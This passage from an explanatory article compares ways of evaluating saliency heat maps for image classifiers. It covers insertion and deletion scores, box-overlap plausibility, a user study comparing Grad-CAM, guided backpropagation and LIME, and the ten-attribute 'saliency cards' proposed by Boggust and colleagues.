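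This case is extreme because ordinary methods don't search for the highest insertion score. The optimised maps would also have looked suspicious on the deletion test, where they scored worse than all 11 established methods. Zhang and McMillan propose a modified search that blocks changes that would move the model's internal values further from those for the original photograph. This reduced the insertion score to between 0.56 and 0.63, depending on the version, and the share that remained after the features were lost fell to the range of the other methods.

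Their check is also limited, because its result depends on which layer the researcher chooses and how many features they switch off. In a version that masks patches instead of feature maps, for use on a vision transformer, the unrestricted search scored 0.453, slightly better than AttnLRP's 0.467. Zhang and McMillan say their measures can rank methods but can't certify one as faithful.

### Overlap with the object

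Many studies also score a map by how much of it falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. This measures only plausibility, as does comparing the map with a person's outline of the object. If a model recognises boxer dogs by the sofa they lie on, a faithful map will highlight the sofa and score badly.

Boggust and colleagues therefore want researchers to use such comparisons only where they know the model relies on the marked features. The tests with planted evidence meet this condition, but a test on an ordinary photograph with a box around the dog doesn't.

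### Testing the maps on people

Another test is whether the maps help people predict what a model will do. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in an online experiment with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method.

The experiment used a ResNet-50 and 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, participants studied three photographs with their heat maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the model classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

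| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven computed measures, including deletion and overlap with the box. Grad-CAM scored best on only two but helped people most. Its advantage over LIME was statistically significant on both tasks, but its advantage over guided backpropagation was significant only for the estimated accuracy. Participants' trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three kinds of map.

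The groups differed by only about three percentage points at most. The experiment also had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped. Still, the result casts some doubt on the computed measures, which favoured guided backpropagation, a method whose maps barely depend on the chosen class.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people did better on the classes whose maps had better computed scores. Better deletion scores went with more accurate estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, and better overlap with the box did so for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. For several other measures, such as insertion with LIME, better scores went with less accurate estimates. These links rest on only 12 classes, so one unusual class could strongly affect them.

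Earlier experiments, as Kares and colleagues summarise them, were no more encouraging. Colin and colleagues (2022) found that Grad-CAM helped people predict the output of one of three classifiers, and that faithfulness measures didn't indicate which maps would be useful. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that a map's overlap with the object didn't indicate how well people could judge whether a prediction was correct. Another study found Grad-CAM and LIME about equally helpful, but it had only 20 participants, who made five predictions per condition.

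A person's success also depends on how easily they can read the map, and a faithful map may be hard to read, so success isn't a pure test of faithfulness either. Experiments with people are most useful when the developer wants to know whether a particular group can use the maps for a particular task.

### Ten attributes instead of one ranking

Boggust and colleagues reject the search for one best method. A heat map reduces a complicated model to one number per pixel, so every method must leave something out. Which omissions a user can accept depends on the task. They propose "saliency cards", short standard descriptions that list a method's properties and test results under ten headings. They derived the headings from 25 papers that introduce methods and 33 evaluations.

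To test the idea, they interviewed nine people: three machine-learning researchers, three developers of heat-map methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. The last two columns show how many of them called each attribute essential and how many called it unimportant. The radiologist discussed only the five attributes marked with an asterisk.

| Attribute | Question | Essential | Unimportant |
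|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism* | Does the method give the same map every time? | 3 | 1 |
| Hyperparameter dependence* | How much do the user's settings change the map? | 3 | 0 |
| Model agnosticism | Does the method work without the model's internals? | 3 | 2 |
| Computational efficiency | How much computation does a map take? | 2 | 5 |
| Semantic directness* | How easily can a layperson understand what the numbers mean? | 2 | 4 |
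| Input sensitivity | Does the map respond to the changes in the image that matter to the model, and only to those? | 5 | 2 |
| Label sensitivity | Does the map change with the chosen class? | 5 | 0 |
| Model sensitivity | Does the map change when the model changes in a meaningful way? | 6 | 1 |
| Minimality* | Does the map mark only what is necessary? | 2 | 4 |
| Perceptual correspondence* | Does what the viewer sees match the numbers? | 3 | 3 |

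Eight of the ten attributes were essential to at least one person and unimportant to another. The biologist wanted minimal maps, because colleagues might otherwise have to examine hundreds of marked positions in a long protein sequence. One developer wanted fuller maps, because a minimal map could omit a shortcut that the model also uses. The radiologist was uncomfortable with maps that change from run to run, but another developer thought they could be useful, because different runs might reveal different sets of evidence that are each enough for the prediction.

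Before seeing the cards, the eight participants who had used heat maps usually chose a method because it was popular. With the cards, they could name what they needed and pick a method within minutes. The interviews don't show that they picked better methods, and four of the nine participants came from the researchers' own professional network.

Like Binder and colleagues, the biologist doubted that randomisation was a fair test of model sensitivity, since the randomised layer may be redundant.

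The interviews support the claim that users need different things, but a user's priorities don't change what a map can reveal. Although the biologist rated model sensitivity as unimportant, a map without it is useless to anyone as an explanation of the model.
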